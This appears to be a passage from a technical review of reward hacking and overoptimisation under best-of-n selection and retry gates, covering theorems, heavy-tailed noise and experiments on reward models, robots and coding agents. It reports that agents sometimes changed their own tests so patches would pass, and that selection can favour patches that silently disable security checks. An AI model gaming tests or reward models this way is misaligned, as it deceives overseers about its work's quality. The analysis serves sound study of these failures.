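The success rates in the table rise to one peak and then fall. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, set out to prove that this is the general pattern. They replace each score by its rank u, the share of the generator's outputs that score lower, so that u is uniform between 0 and 1. The rank of the best of n then has the density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which moves towards 1 as n grows. If r(u) is the average true reward of outputs at rank u, the expected true reward of best-of-n is

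f(n) = ∫₀¹ r(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du

Their theorem states that f changes direction at most once. It applies to any family of selection rules, such as best-of-n, in which stronger selection steadily shifts probability towards higher ranks. It also requires the true reward to be bounded, as it is when the reward is simply whether an output is correct.

That leaves four possible patterns. According to Khalaf and colleagues, the slope of r at the lowest and highest ranks determines which one occurs. They call the pattern reward hacking when r rises at the lowest ranks and falls at the highest. For the normal score distributions that Yano and colleagues studied, one can identify the pattern from the means and spreads.

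| Higher mean score | Larger spread | True success as n grows | Name used by Khalaf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | Correct outputs | Rises throughout | Monotonic improvement |
| Correct outputs | Wrong outputs | Rises, then falls | Reward hacking |
| Wrong outputs | Correct outputs | Falls, then rises | Reward grokking |
| Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs | Falls throughout | Immediate decline |

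The theorem is too broad as stated, however. Consider the bounded true reward

r(u) = 0.2 + 0.6u − 0.7u²⁰ + 0.8u²⁰⁰⁰

True reward rises over most of the range of ranks, drops steeply over the top tenth and recovers in the top 0.1%. Under best-of-n, each term uᵏ averages n/(n + k), so the average true reward is easy to compute. It is 0.47 for a single output, 0.56 for n = 4, 0.23 for n = 200 and 0.77 for n = 10,000. The average therefore rises, falls and rises again as n grows, with two turning points. The proof relies on a classical result about how often a function's average can change sign when the distribution shifts. That result requires the function to stay fixed, but the function in the proof changes with n.

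A narrower version holds. If r changes direction at most once as the rank increases, then so does f as n increases. The example with normally distributed scores meets this condition, since the chance of being correct rises up to a score of 1.8 and then falls. Real predictors may often meet it too, but a developer who tunes n by searching for a single peak would have to check, because the search depends on it.

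The formula for f also shows when a flaw at the top of the ranking begins to matter. The winner's average rank is n/(n + 1), which is 0.90 for n = 9 and 0.99 for n = 99. If a predictor goes wrong only in the top 1% of ranks, best-of-8 will rarely select from that region but best-of-100 will do so most of the time, so a test at small n can miss the problem.

### Heavy tails

If the noise is independent of true value, the effect of selection depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Suppose the true value V is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its average is 0.5, and we accept every output whose score V + X is above a threshold t, where X is the noise.

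Suppose first that the noise is exponential with mean 0.2. The chance that the noise exceeds x is then e^(−5x), so an output of value v passes a threshold t above 1 with probability e^(−5(t − v)). Raising t lowers this chance by the same factor for every v, so the mix of accepted outputs doesn't change. Selection is useful at first, but once the threshold passes 1, raising it further increases the scores of the accepted outputs without increasing their average true value, which stays at 0.81.

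Now suppose the chance that the noise exceeds x falls like 1/x³. At a threshold of 2, an output of value 1 is eight times as likely to pass as an output of value 0. At a threshold of 10 it is only 1.37 times as likely, and at 100 only 1.03 times. The average true value of accepted outputs falls from 0.67 to 0.53 and then to 0.50, the same as with no selection. Almost every output that passes the highest threshold does so because its noise is very large.

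Noise of this kind is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They assume that error and true value are independent, that the error has a heavy tail of a standard kind, and that the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail. As the threshold rises, the expected true value of accepted outputs returns to the average of unselected ones. If the error's tail is instead lighter than any exponential, as with normal noise, and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit.

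How an extreme score arises depends on how heavy the tails of value and error are. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains that a normal variable at least 4 standard deviations above its mean has less than a 1% chance of being at least 5 above. Because extreme values are so rare in normal distributions, a very high score (value plus error) most likely comes from both being fairly high. With heavy tails, it most likely comes from one being enormous and the other ordinary, and the enormous one will be the error if the error has the heavier tail.

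Limiting the KL divergence is also a less effective way to limit selection pressure when scores have heavy tails. Suppose one output in a million has an erroneous score of 1,000,000, and training raises its frequency to one in a thousand. The KL divergence is less than 0.01 nats, but the average score rises by about 1,000. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed scores, the average can rise by any amount while the KL divergence stays arbitrarily close to zero.

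Kwa and colleagues also tested whether real reward models have heavy-tailed scores, using models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 outputs from a chat model looked roughly normal, as did the smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens. The larger model's scores for random strings were harder to classify. They also searched for token sequences with exceptionally high scores and found none that would raise the average score much at a low KL divergence. This is somewhat reassuring, but 16,000 outputs reveal little about selection much harder than best-of-16,000. Another limitation is that the test measured the tail of the whole score rather than the tail of the error, though Kwa and colleagues expect the two to match in practice.

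One suggested protection when training with a KL penalty is a bounded reward. In best-of-n, this gives no protection if the developer only squeezes the existing scores into the range from 0 to 1, because the outputs stay in the same order and the same one wins.

### Dependence between error and quality

If a predictor's errors are independent of true value, selecting by its scores can be useless, but it can't be worse on average than choosing at random. An output with a higher true value needs less luck to pass any threshold, so the accepted outputs are at least as good on average as the rest. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* sets this result as an exercise and adds that it fails if error and value are related. In that case, hard selection can do worse than chance even if the errors average zero at every level of true value.

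That is what happened in the example with n* = 23. The scores were normally distributed, so the tails were light, but errors were larger for wrong outputs than for correct ones. That difference in spread was enough to make harder selection harmful. At n = 1,000, only 35% of the selected outputs were correct, compared with 50% of all outputs. A score on another scale might put the means further apart than the true values are, but rescaling doesn't change which output wins.

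Dependence seems likely in practice, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real reward models seem to violate their independence assumption. The post's reason is that more complicated plans tend both to have larger effects, good or bad, and to be harder to evaluate. The same is true of a thousand-line rewrite of a program compared with a ten-line patch. Dependence can also help, since a formal proof that a computer can check is both better and easier to evaluate than a vague argument.

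*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses the mathematics of heavy tails to argue that real objectives are unlikely to meet the narrow conditions under which strong optimisation stays safe, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. It therefore calls for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI systems. For best-of-n, the claim about the breaking point is too strong. A developer with correctness labels for many outputs can estimate, before using any of them, the success rate at every n up to about the number of outputs per prompt. The claim is more convincing when selection is harder than anything in the data, because the top scores then come from a region the developer has never sampled. Extrapolating to that region would be unreliable, since n* is sensitive to small errors in the spreads.

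### A bound that needs no assumption about tails

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a guarantee that doesn't require normal scores, light tails or independent errors. It uses the predictor's mean squared error ε², the average of (score − true reward)² over the generator's ordinary outputs for a prompt. True reward lies between 0 and some maximum R. The guarantee limits the *regret*, which is how much less true reward best-of-N earns than some better way of choosing outputs. Leaving out constant factors, it is

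regret ≤ R · C · ln(R/ε) / N + √(N · ε²)

C measures how rare the better outputs are for the generator. If we compare against a selector that returns only correct outputs, in the same proportions as the generator writes them, C is 1 divided by the share of the generator's outputs that are correct. The coding assistant's outputs are correct 40% of the time, so C is 2.5. The bound applies once N exceeds a constant times C · ln(R/ε).

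The part that shrinks as 1/N reflects the chance of not having drawn a good output yet. The part that grows as the square root of N reflects the predictor's errors. Best-of-N draws N outputs, so it is at most N times as likely as a single draw to return any given output. The mean squared error on selected outputs is therefore at most N · ε², where ε is the predictor's typical error, and the average error is at most the square root of that, √N · ε. If ε is 0.01, this limit is 0.04 for N = 16, 0.1 for N = 100 and 0.5 for N = 2,500.

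Balancing the two parts gives a best N of roughly (R · C/ε)^(2/3), apart from the logarithm, and a regret proportional to ε^(2/3). Reducing the predictor's typical error to one eighth would quadruple the best N and cut the guaranteed regret to a quarter.

Huang and colleagues show that the growth with N can actually occur. They construct cases in which best-of-N loses about √(N · ε²) because the predictor badly overrates a few outputs that the generator rarely writes. They also show that no choice of N lets best-of-N improve on ε^(2/3) in general, although other selection rules can reach a regret proportional to ε. Best-of-N can match that rate only under the stronger condition that no output is much more likely under the better way of choosing than under the generator.

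For many success predictors, the bound is too loose to be a useful forecast. The tidiness predictor has a mean squared error of 0.065 on its 1,000 test patches. Even if the omitted constants were 1, √(N · ε²) would exceed 1 from N = 16 onwards, and a regret of 1 is the worst possible when true reward is either 0 or 1. Yet best-of-N with that predictor would settle at 92% correct. Huang and colleagues note that mean squared error may not be the tightest measure, so their bounds may be conservative. Two predictors can have the same mean squared error even if one's errors are spread evenly over all outputs and the other's are concentrated among its highest-scored outputs, and the bound has to allow for the second case. Huang and colleagues add that the N at which harm begins may be impossible to know in practice, especially for an individual prompt.

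## How much quality has been lost in best-of-n experiments?

To measure how much quality best-of-n loses, researchers need the true quality of every output that might be selected, which can mean thousands of outputs per prompt. Paying people to judge them all would cost too much. Many experiments therefore use a *gold model*, a large reward model whose scores are treated as the true quality. Researchers use the gold model to compare pairs of outputs, then train a smaller reward model, the success predictor, on the results. They run best-of-n with the predictor's scores and plot the selected outputs' average predictor score and average gold score as n grows. If the gold score falls while the predictor's score still rises, they call it *overoptimisation*.

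### The first measurements

OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* introduced this design in 2022. Its gold model had 6 billion parameters, and its predictors had between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to ordinary instructions, and the researchers kept a tenth of the pairs for testing.

The average gold score of the selected answers first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the researchers fitted the gain over a single output with

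gain = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the predictor. They chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, so the fit at high n was a real forecast.

The formula implies that quality falls slowly after the peak. The gain is greatest at d = α/2β and disappears at twice that value, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the best n is 100, for example, best-of-1,000 loses about 8% of the peak gain, best-of-10,000 loses about 26%, and the whole gain is lost only when n reaches about 5 million. At least in this setting, a developer who uses ten times the best n uses ten times as much compute as needed but loses a much smaller share of the quality gain.

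Larger predictors reached higher gold scores, and β fell smoothly as they grew. The researchers attribute the β term mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which hard selection finds answers unlike those the predictor learned from. With fewer than about 2,000 training comparisons, predictors of every size did little better than guessing. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons barely helped, while training on 8,000 different comparisons helped substantially. In a test of only two generator sizes, the larger generator gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

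### How the peak depends on data

OpenAI's researchers found no clear rule for how the amount of training data affects the results. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for one with newer and larger models in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their predictors have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained predictors on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then tested each on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers per prompt. For each predictor, they recorded the highest average gold gain at any n they tried.

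If M is the number of comparisons, this peak gain closely follows

peak gain = a + b√(ln M)

where a and b are fitted constants. More data keeps helping, but less and less. Going from 6,000 comparisons to 60,000 adds about an eighth less than going from 600 to 6,000 did.

For the smallest predictor, the formula explains 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 57% for a straight line in M. But a formula that uses ln M instead of the square root of ln M explains 99.0%, and the two are hard to tell apart with ten predictors. The square root fits significantly better for the two larger predictors with noise-free labels. When the researchers added noise that flipped about a third of the labels, the fits dropped to around 95%, and ln M did slightly better for the smallest predictor. The evidence for roughly logarithmic growth is therefore much stronger than that for the square root.

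Aouad and colleagues also derive the square root from a simple model. Gold scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a share p of all possible answers is relevant to any given prompt, and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Then

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The limit on data arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. In the theory, a comparison gives no information about any other answer, so the developer can do no better than pick the best relevant answer among those compared. But real reward models generalise to new answers, and all the gains in the experiment came from generalising, since every test prompt was new. The theory represents this only through p, so its good fit is weak evidence for the explanation.

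The theory suggests increasing K in step with ln M. For best-of-n, K is about ln n − 1, so a developer with twice the data could use about twice the n. But nobody knows p for a real predictor, so the rule doesn't give n itself. The fitted law also describes only the height of the peak, so a developer can't use it to calculate how much quality is lost beyond the peak.

### What a gold model cannot show

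One of OpenAI's examples shows the weakness of the design. It uses a predictor with 12 million parameters and the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| n | Selected answer | Predictor's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
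| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The best-of-30,000 answer has the highest gold score in the table. Most people would say the answer to the riddle is a sponge, and that selection went wrong after n = 10. The gold score doesn't reflect this loss because the gold model also overrates the pothole answer.

The predictor learned from the gold model's labels, so the two are likely to share some errors, and those errors don't show up as lost quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* acknowledges the related problem that even human labels can differ from what people want. A simulated robot hand, for example, learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar rise and fall when training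 directly on preferences, but they judged quality with GPT-4, which is also a stand-in for what people want. Gold-model experiments are good evidence about the shape of the curve but much weaker evidence about how many users would get a worse answer.

### Learned and exact predictors on programs

Running a program gives a better measure of its true quality. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, generated tasks from hidden programs, each a chain of four simple operations such as "add 1" or "square". A candidate program's true score is the share of eight test inputs for which it gives the same output as the hidden program. One predictor runs the candidate and so computes this score exactly. The other is a simple regression, fitted to 1,000 labelled programs per task, that predicts the score from which operations appear, which ones are adjacent and how long the program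 is.

A single random candidate had an average true score of 0.079. With the exact predictor, the average rose steadily to 0.831 at n = 2,048. With the learned predictor, it peaked near n = 512 and then lost most of its gain, falling to 0.104 at n = 2,048, slightly above random, while the predicted score kept rising.

The exact predictor's curve could not have fallen, because when a predictor ranks all outputs correctly, an extra draw can replace the winner only with something better. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model with this property is optimal for best-of-n. The interesting result is therefore the fall in the learned predictor's curve, which a larger test only partly reproduced.

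Reddy M and Karmakar repeated the experiment with a language of about 10 billion possible programs instead of about 46,000, and fixed most of their criteria in advance. The simple predictor's selections reached a true score of 0.191 at n = 256 and scored 0.184 at n = 4,096, a difference well within chance. A stronger predictor, which combined many decision trees and used 359 features of each program, kept improving, from 0.056 to 0.357 at n = 4,096. Both fell further behind the exact predictor as n grew. The stronger predictor achieved 94% of the exact predictor's true score at low n and 59% at n = 4,096, while the simple predictor's share fell from 94% to 32%.

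The researchers had also registered a test for whether the true score declined with the stronger predictor, but later rejected it as invalid. The test compared the true score at the largest n with the highest true score on the same curve. On a noisy curve, an earlier point will often be highest by luck, so the test will often find a decline even when the underlying curve only rises. The same caution applies to any claim about a peak based on a few noisy points.

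Reddy M and Karmakar then tried language models as judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote Python functions, and either the same model or the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the code without running it. On a standard set of short programming problems, the weaker judge achieved 84% of a perfect selector's score at n = 2 and 73% at n = 32. The stronger judge's share fell from 86% to 82%, which could be chance. A perfect selector's score also rises with n, so these shares can fall even if the selected code doesn't get worse. The problems were also easy, and the researchers had to drop half of them because every candidate had the same true score.

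### Robots that select unsafe movements

Lost quality is easier to see when a bad choice has physical consequences. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated robot arm. The generator turns camera images and an instruction into short sequences of movements. The predictor runs each candidate sequence in a physics simulator and scores it, weighting safety and task progress equally. The robot carries out the highest-scoring sequence, and the process repeats.

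The researchers added errors to the predictor's simulator but not to the world where the robot acts. In one version, the simulated object positions are wrong, typically by about 10 centimetres in each direction. In the other two, the simulated arm responds too weakly or too strongly to commands. The results below are from 60 tasks with ten runs each.

| Selection | Tasks completed safely | Runs with a safety violation |
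|---|---|---|
| None (n = 1) | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| n = 75, wrong object positions | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| n = 75, arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| n = 75, arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 9.5% |
| n = 75, accurate simulator | 49.8% | 4.5% |

On average, selection with a flawed predictor still helped a little. Two of the three flawed simulators produced most of the possible gain in safe completion, but all three produced less than half of the possible reduction in violations.

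In some groups of tasks, a larger n erased earlier gains. On the hardest tasks involving human safety, with the arm that responds too strongly, safe completion fell from 82% at n = 30 to 70% at n = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. With 18 runs per task instead of ten, safe completion fell by a similar amount, from 77% to 64%. In a banana-placing task with the arm that responds too weakly, violations rose from four runs in ten at n = 5 to eight in ten at n = 50. Khattar and colleagues picked these examples after seeing the results, so the average over all 60 tasks is a better guide to the usual effect of a larger n.

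To explain the violations, the researchers separated two kinds of unsafe choice. In the first, the predictor correctly forecasts a violation but scores the progress as outweighing it, which can happen even with an accurate simulator. In the second, it wrongly forecasts that a movement is safe. To isolate the second kind, they took saved decisions from the runs with wrong object positions and allowed only movements forecast to be safe. The number of decisions that led to an unsafe movement rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75.

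Part of this rise may come from 268 decisions in which none of the first 5 candidates looked safe, so the rule chose nothing. With 75 candidates, at least one always looked safe. When nearly every movement is dangerous, a movement that looks safe is more likely than usual to be dangerous. The other two simulator errors showed the same trend without this complication, with missed violations rising from 17 to 50 and from 16 to 42 as n grew. A filter based on the predictor's forecasts can't remove these choices, because the predictor forecast them to be safe.

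The fall in safe completion on the human-safety tasks is harder to explain this way, because the predictor's average score fell there too. The easiest obstacle-avoidance tasks with wrong object positions show overoptimisation more clearly. Between n = 30 and n = 75, the predictor's average score rose from 0.182 to 0.202, while the accurate simulator's score for the same movements fell from 0.023 to 0.022. Safe completions fell from 16 to 10 out of 50 runs.

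### Where quality does not fall

Most combinations of task and reward model show no decline in quality at moderate n. *Whether or Where?* tested 13 reward models on five public sets of problems with checkable answers, using up to 32 answers per prompt. In one of the 65 combinations, correctness clearly rose and then fell, peaking at n = 2 and dropping 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. In three others, choosing between even two answers lowered correctness, and the loss reached 8 to 17 points by n = 32. All four cases were in code generation.

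One of the three harmful models has 340 billion parameters, so size alone did not prevent harm. How well a predictor ranked answers on the task mattered more. The researchers looked for combinations where a smaller n gave better results on data not used to choose n. A reward model's accuracy at scoring correct answers above wrong ones identified these combinations with an AUROC of 0.97. A measure based only on the top eighth of scores reached 0.98, a difference within the margin of error.

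But three of the four failures began at n = 2, where ranking accuracy determines the outcome. Failures that begin at a much larger n would be harder to spot this way.

The researchers also generated 256 answers to each problem in two sets of mathematics problems. When four reward models read both the question and the answer, as usual, the researchers found no statistically supported decline in the correctness of the selected answers. Correctness did decline when they gave a reward model called Tulu only the answer. It peaked at n = 4 and fell 6 points by n = 256. The missing question was probably not the whole cause, because hiding the question while keeping the usual chat format produced no clear decline. A predictor that works well in its normal format may therefore fail under selection if it is given text in a different format.

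Experiments with even 256 answers per problem don't test the effects of much stronger selection. According to a bound in *Whether or Where?*, a flaw that affects only the top 0.1% of scores can change the success rate by at most about 3 percentage points at n = 32, which is too small for most experiments to detect, but by up to 63 points at n = 1,000.

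## Does a pass/fail gate with retries have the same problem?

A gate doesn't compare outputs with each other, so an extra attempt can't replace a correct output with a wrong one that scores higher. For any one prompt, retrying until an output passes doesn't change precision, the share of passing outputs that are correct. Across a mix of easy and hard prompts, retries lower precision because the outputs they add come mostly from the hard prompts, where a larger share of passing outputs is wrong.

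### One prompt

Suppose the generator answers a prompt correctly with probability p. The gate accepts a share t of the correct outputs (the *true-accept rate*) and a share f of the wrong ones (the *false-accept rate*). One attempt produces an accepted correct output with probability pt and an accepted wrong one with probability (1 − p)f, so

precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

For the coding assistant's first 1,000 patches, p was 0.4, t was 0.6 and f was 0.03, which gives 0.24/0.258, or 93%.

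Now let the generator try again after each rejection, up to N times. Write s for pt + (1 − p)f, the chance that the gate accepts any given attempt. The kth attempt happens only if the gate rejected the k − 1 before it, which has probability (1 − s)^(k−1). Adding up the attempts, the chance of ending with an accepted correct output is

pt · (1 + (1 − s) + … + (1 − s)^(N−1)) = (pt/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

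The chance of ending with an accepted wrong output is the same expression with (1 − p)f in place of the first pt. Retries multiply both chances by the same factor, so the precision stays at pt/s. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves that the formula also holds if the system draws all N outputs at once and picks at random among those that pass. As N grows, the success rate approaches pt/s but can't exceed it.

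The derivation assumes that attempts are independent and have the same p each time. That assumption fails if the generator gets feedback on why the gate rejected its last output. The derivation still covers prompts that the generator can't solve at all. If p is 0 and f is above 0, unlimited retries are certain to end in a wrong output.

### A mix of prompts

Suppose half of the prompts are easy for the generator (p = 0.9) and half are hard (p = 0.05). The gate has t = 0.95 and f = 0.10 on both. Its precision is 98.8% on the easy prompts and 33.3% on the hard ones. The table shows what the gate accepts from 1,000 prompts.

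| Attempts allowed | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 451 | 53 | 90% |
| 2 | 529 | 94 | 85% |
| 5 | 584 | 185 | 76% |
| 10 | 625 | 267 | 70% |
| Unlimited | 661 | 339 | 66% |

The gate is the same in every row. With one attempt, it rejects most outputs for hard prompts, so only 14% of accepted outputs come from those prompts. That share rises to half with unlimited retries, because every prompt eventually gets an accepted output. Unlimited retries add 210 correct outputs and 287 wrong ones over a single attempt.

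The number of attempts it took to get an accepted output is evidence of whether that output is correct. In this example, outputs accepted on the first attempt are correct 90% of the time, those accepted on the second 65% of the time, and those accepted on the third 42% of the time. The figure keeps falling towards 33% because each rejection makes it more likely that the prompt is hard. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves a similar result for training data in mathematics, where the expected share of wrong answers among accepted ones rises with the number of attempts needed to get one. A developer who logs the attempt number can therefore be more suspicious of outputs accepted late.

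People forecasting what retries will achieve can easily overlook the mix of easy and hard prompts. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measures the value of a judge as its precision minus the generator's accuracy, and describes this as the gain in the limit of unlimited resampling. In tests on 144 pairs of generator and judge, with up to ten attempts per problem, the measure predicted which pairs gained most. Models gained least from judging their own answers and most from a judge of another model family. But precision computed over a whole set of problems equals the accuracy in that limit only if the problems are equally hard. In the example, the overall precision is 90% but the limit is 66%, the average of the precisions on the two kinds of prompt, so the measure can overstate the gain even when it ranks judges well.

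Whether the extra outputs are worth having depends on the cost of a false accept. If it costs c times as much as a correct output is worth, another attempt at a prompt pays off on average only if

pt > c(1 − p)f

On the hard prompts, this requires c to be below one half. The developer usually can't tell which prompts are hard, but a cap on attempts partly separates them from the easy ones, most of which pass early. If a false accept does as much harm as a correct output does good, the best cap in the example is two attempts. If it does four times as much harm, the best cap is one attempt.

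### Rare failures and strict thresholds

A gate can also make a rare kind of failure common. Suppose a kind of bad output, such as a patch that silently disables a security check, makes up a share d of the generator's outputs, and the gate accepts a share a of all outputs. Then

P(bad | accepted) = P(bad and accepted) / P(accepted) ≤ d/a

The inequality holds because the bad outputs that pass can't outnumber the bad outputs that exist. If d is 0.1% and the gate accepts 1% of outputs, bad outputs can make up as much as 10% of those accepted. That happens if the gate accepts every bad output, which it might do when the same trait makes an output bad and earns it a high score. A developer who inspects 300 ungated outputs would most likely see no bad ones.

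The bound holds for any predictor and matches the one for best-of-n, which can make a given output at most n times as likely. A gate that accepts 1% of outputs takes 100 attempts on average for each accepted output, and like best-of-100, it can make a given output at most 100 times as likely. The gate applies slightly more selection pressure, at 4.6 nats against 3.6 for best-of-100.

Raising the threshold is therefore very different from allowing more retries. Retries leave t and f alone, but a higher threshold lowers both, and precision improves only if f falls by the larger factor. This is clearest when we write the precision formula as odds:

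correct : wrong among accepted outputs = p/(1 − p) × t/f

The earlier example, in which best-of-n peaked near n = 8, shows what can go wrong. Half of the outputs were correct, and the wrong outputs scored lower on average, but their scores varied more. A gate on the same scores gives the following results.

| Threshold | Acceptance rate | Average attempts per accepted output | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
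| 0 | 70% | 1.4 | 64% |
| 1 | 35% | 2.8 | 71% |
| 2 | 7.7% | 13 | 69% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 161 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.03% | about 3,900 | 17% |

At a threshold of 3, the gate takes 161 attempts on average to accept an output, and that output is no more likely to be right than if the gate accepted everything. Best-of-200 selection using the same scores is right 51% of the time.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that the resemblance is general. For a fixed prompt, retrying against an ever stricter threshold and best-of-n with ever larger n converge to the same accuracy, which depends only on p and on the ratio t/f at the very top of the scores. Under weak assumptions, the gate reaches that accuracy with less compute. In the table, for example, an average of 2.8 attempts does slightly better than best-of-8. They also prove that results at low compute don't determine results at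 high compute, because lenient and strict thresholds depend on different parts of the score distribution. A developer who has tested a gate only at a lenient threshold therefore can't infer how it will behave at a strict one.

### The first study, on short programs

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) established this limit for code written by language models in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used the short Python tasks in HumanEval and MBPP, which have a few tests each, and treated those tests as the gate. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add far more extensive tests to the same tasks, and passing these counted as true success. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per task for HumanEval+ and 50 for MBPP+. The researchers dropped tasks in which the original tests rejected programs that passed the extended ones, so t was effectively 1.

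Among programs that passed the gate, those from weaker models were wrong more often, and the error rate rose roughly linearly as models got weaker, across several model families. Several of the weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. Poor tests on a subset of the tasks caused most of the gap. For example, one task asked for the positive numbers in a list, and a program that also converted every number to an integer passed because the original tests contained only integers.

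Stroebl and colleagues then assigned a value of 1 to a correct program and a penalty to a false accept, and recorded the average reward for each cap up to 200 attempts. The best cap was often below 10, even with free compute. With a penalty of 4, it was at most 5 for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they compared. With a high enough penalty, it was zero, meaning that the model was not worth using for these tasks. The share of false accepts rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B and much more slowly for the Code Llama models, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

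They attribute the rise itself to the mix of tasks, most of which the models solved either nearly every time or hardly ever. In their simplified model for Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy, each solved with probability p = 0.87 per attempt, and 42% are hard, with p = 0.13. The gate accepts every correct program (t = 1) and a quarter of incorrect ones (f = 0.25). Precision is then 84% with one attempt and 72% with unlimited attempts. If a false accept does as much harm as a correct program does good, the best cap is two attempts.

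Iyengar repeated the measurement with the same released programs and found that f, the share of wrong programs that pass, rose with the model's ability on HumanEval+. It went from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, with a rank correlation of 0.97 across 17 models. This and the seemingly opposite result from Stroebl and colleagues can both be true, because they report the share of passing programs that are wrong. A strong model's mistakes are subtler, so a larger share of them pass, but it makes far fewer mistakes. If Vicuna-7B and GPT-4o had success rates of 10% and 87% (invented figures), the formula would give precisions of 88% and 96%.

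The rise in f matters when a developer upgrades the generator and keeps the gate. For reward models, resetting the threshold may be enough to fix this. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models passed more wrong answers from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters than from one with 8 billion. When Iyengar reset the thresholds so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still passed more wrong answers from the larger model. Unit tests have no threshold to reset, so the developer has to write more of them.

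### Newer models and coding agents

In real software, a new bug rarely comes with a test that detects it, so coding agents write their own. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) studied this on 449 bugs in open-source Python projects. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first patch passed the generated test for 229 bugs, but 50 of these patches (22%) failed the projects' real tests. For the other 220 bugs, the model revised the patch or the test for up to 15 rounds. This produced 22 more passing patches, but 14 of them failed the real tests, which raised the share of wrong patches among those that passed to 25.5%. For GPT-4o, that share rose from 33.0% to 35.9%.

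These are revisions rather than independent retries, so there are two possible explanations. The bugs left after the first round are harder, and a model that can see the test can write a patch that fits only the test. In four of the 22 cases, the model changed the test. But when Claude learned only that the patch had not passed, 8 of the 14 new passes were still wrong. This suggests that harder bugs are a large part of the cause, though so few cases are only weak evidence. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of the field, rightly cautions that the experiment doesn't show that every form of test-guided revision makes repairs worse.

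A more recent experiment shows that the outcome depends on who writes the tests. In *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), one agent wrote a test and another repaired the code, making up to five revisions and stopping as soon as the code passed. The repair agent was always Qwen-3.5-35B, an open model. The table gives the share of bugs it fixed on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 bugs.

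| Source of the tests | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| No tests, first patch submitted | 61.2% |
| The same Qwen model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 65.3% |
| The benchmark's own tests for the bug | 69.4% |

Only 22% of the Qwen model's tests failed on the original code and passed on the reference fix, compared with 88% of GPT-5.6-sol's. False rejections also do harm in this experiment, because when a bad test rejects a correct patch, the agent revises the patch and may submit a worse one. With GPT-5.6 in both roles, tests raised the share fixed from 81.5% to 85.7%. On SWE-bench Pro, where fixes must pass more tests on average, they raised it only from 61.6% to 62.3%, although the benchmark's own tests would have raised it to 73.4%.

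*SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct estimates of t and f for tests that current agents write. The researchers ran each agent's tests against 82,579 patches that other agents had written for 619 bugs, using the official tests to label each patch correct or wrong. GPT-5.6-sol's tests rejected 89% of the wrong patches but accepted only 50% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 5's tests rejected 86% and accepted 67%, so t is about 0.67 and f is at most 0.14 (runs without a clear result count as neither acceptances nor rejections). A gate with Opus 5's rates would have a precision of about 83% on a bug that the generator fixes half of the time, and about 20% on one that it fixes 5% of the time. These figures are rough because they left out the easiest bugs and removed near-duplicate patches, so the sample differs from what any one agent would produce.

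False rejections are also the reason to retry. Iyengar examined an agent whose single attempts fixed 32.5% of SWE-bench Verified bugs. Shipping only patches that a language-model judge scored at 0.5 or more lowered the fix rate to 25.1%, because the judge rejected correct patches and the agent had no second attempt. The best plan used a lenient threshold for two attempts per bug and a stricter one for four or more.

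### Can better tests or proof checkers remove the limit?

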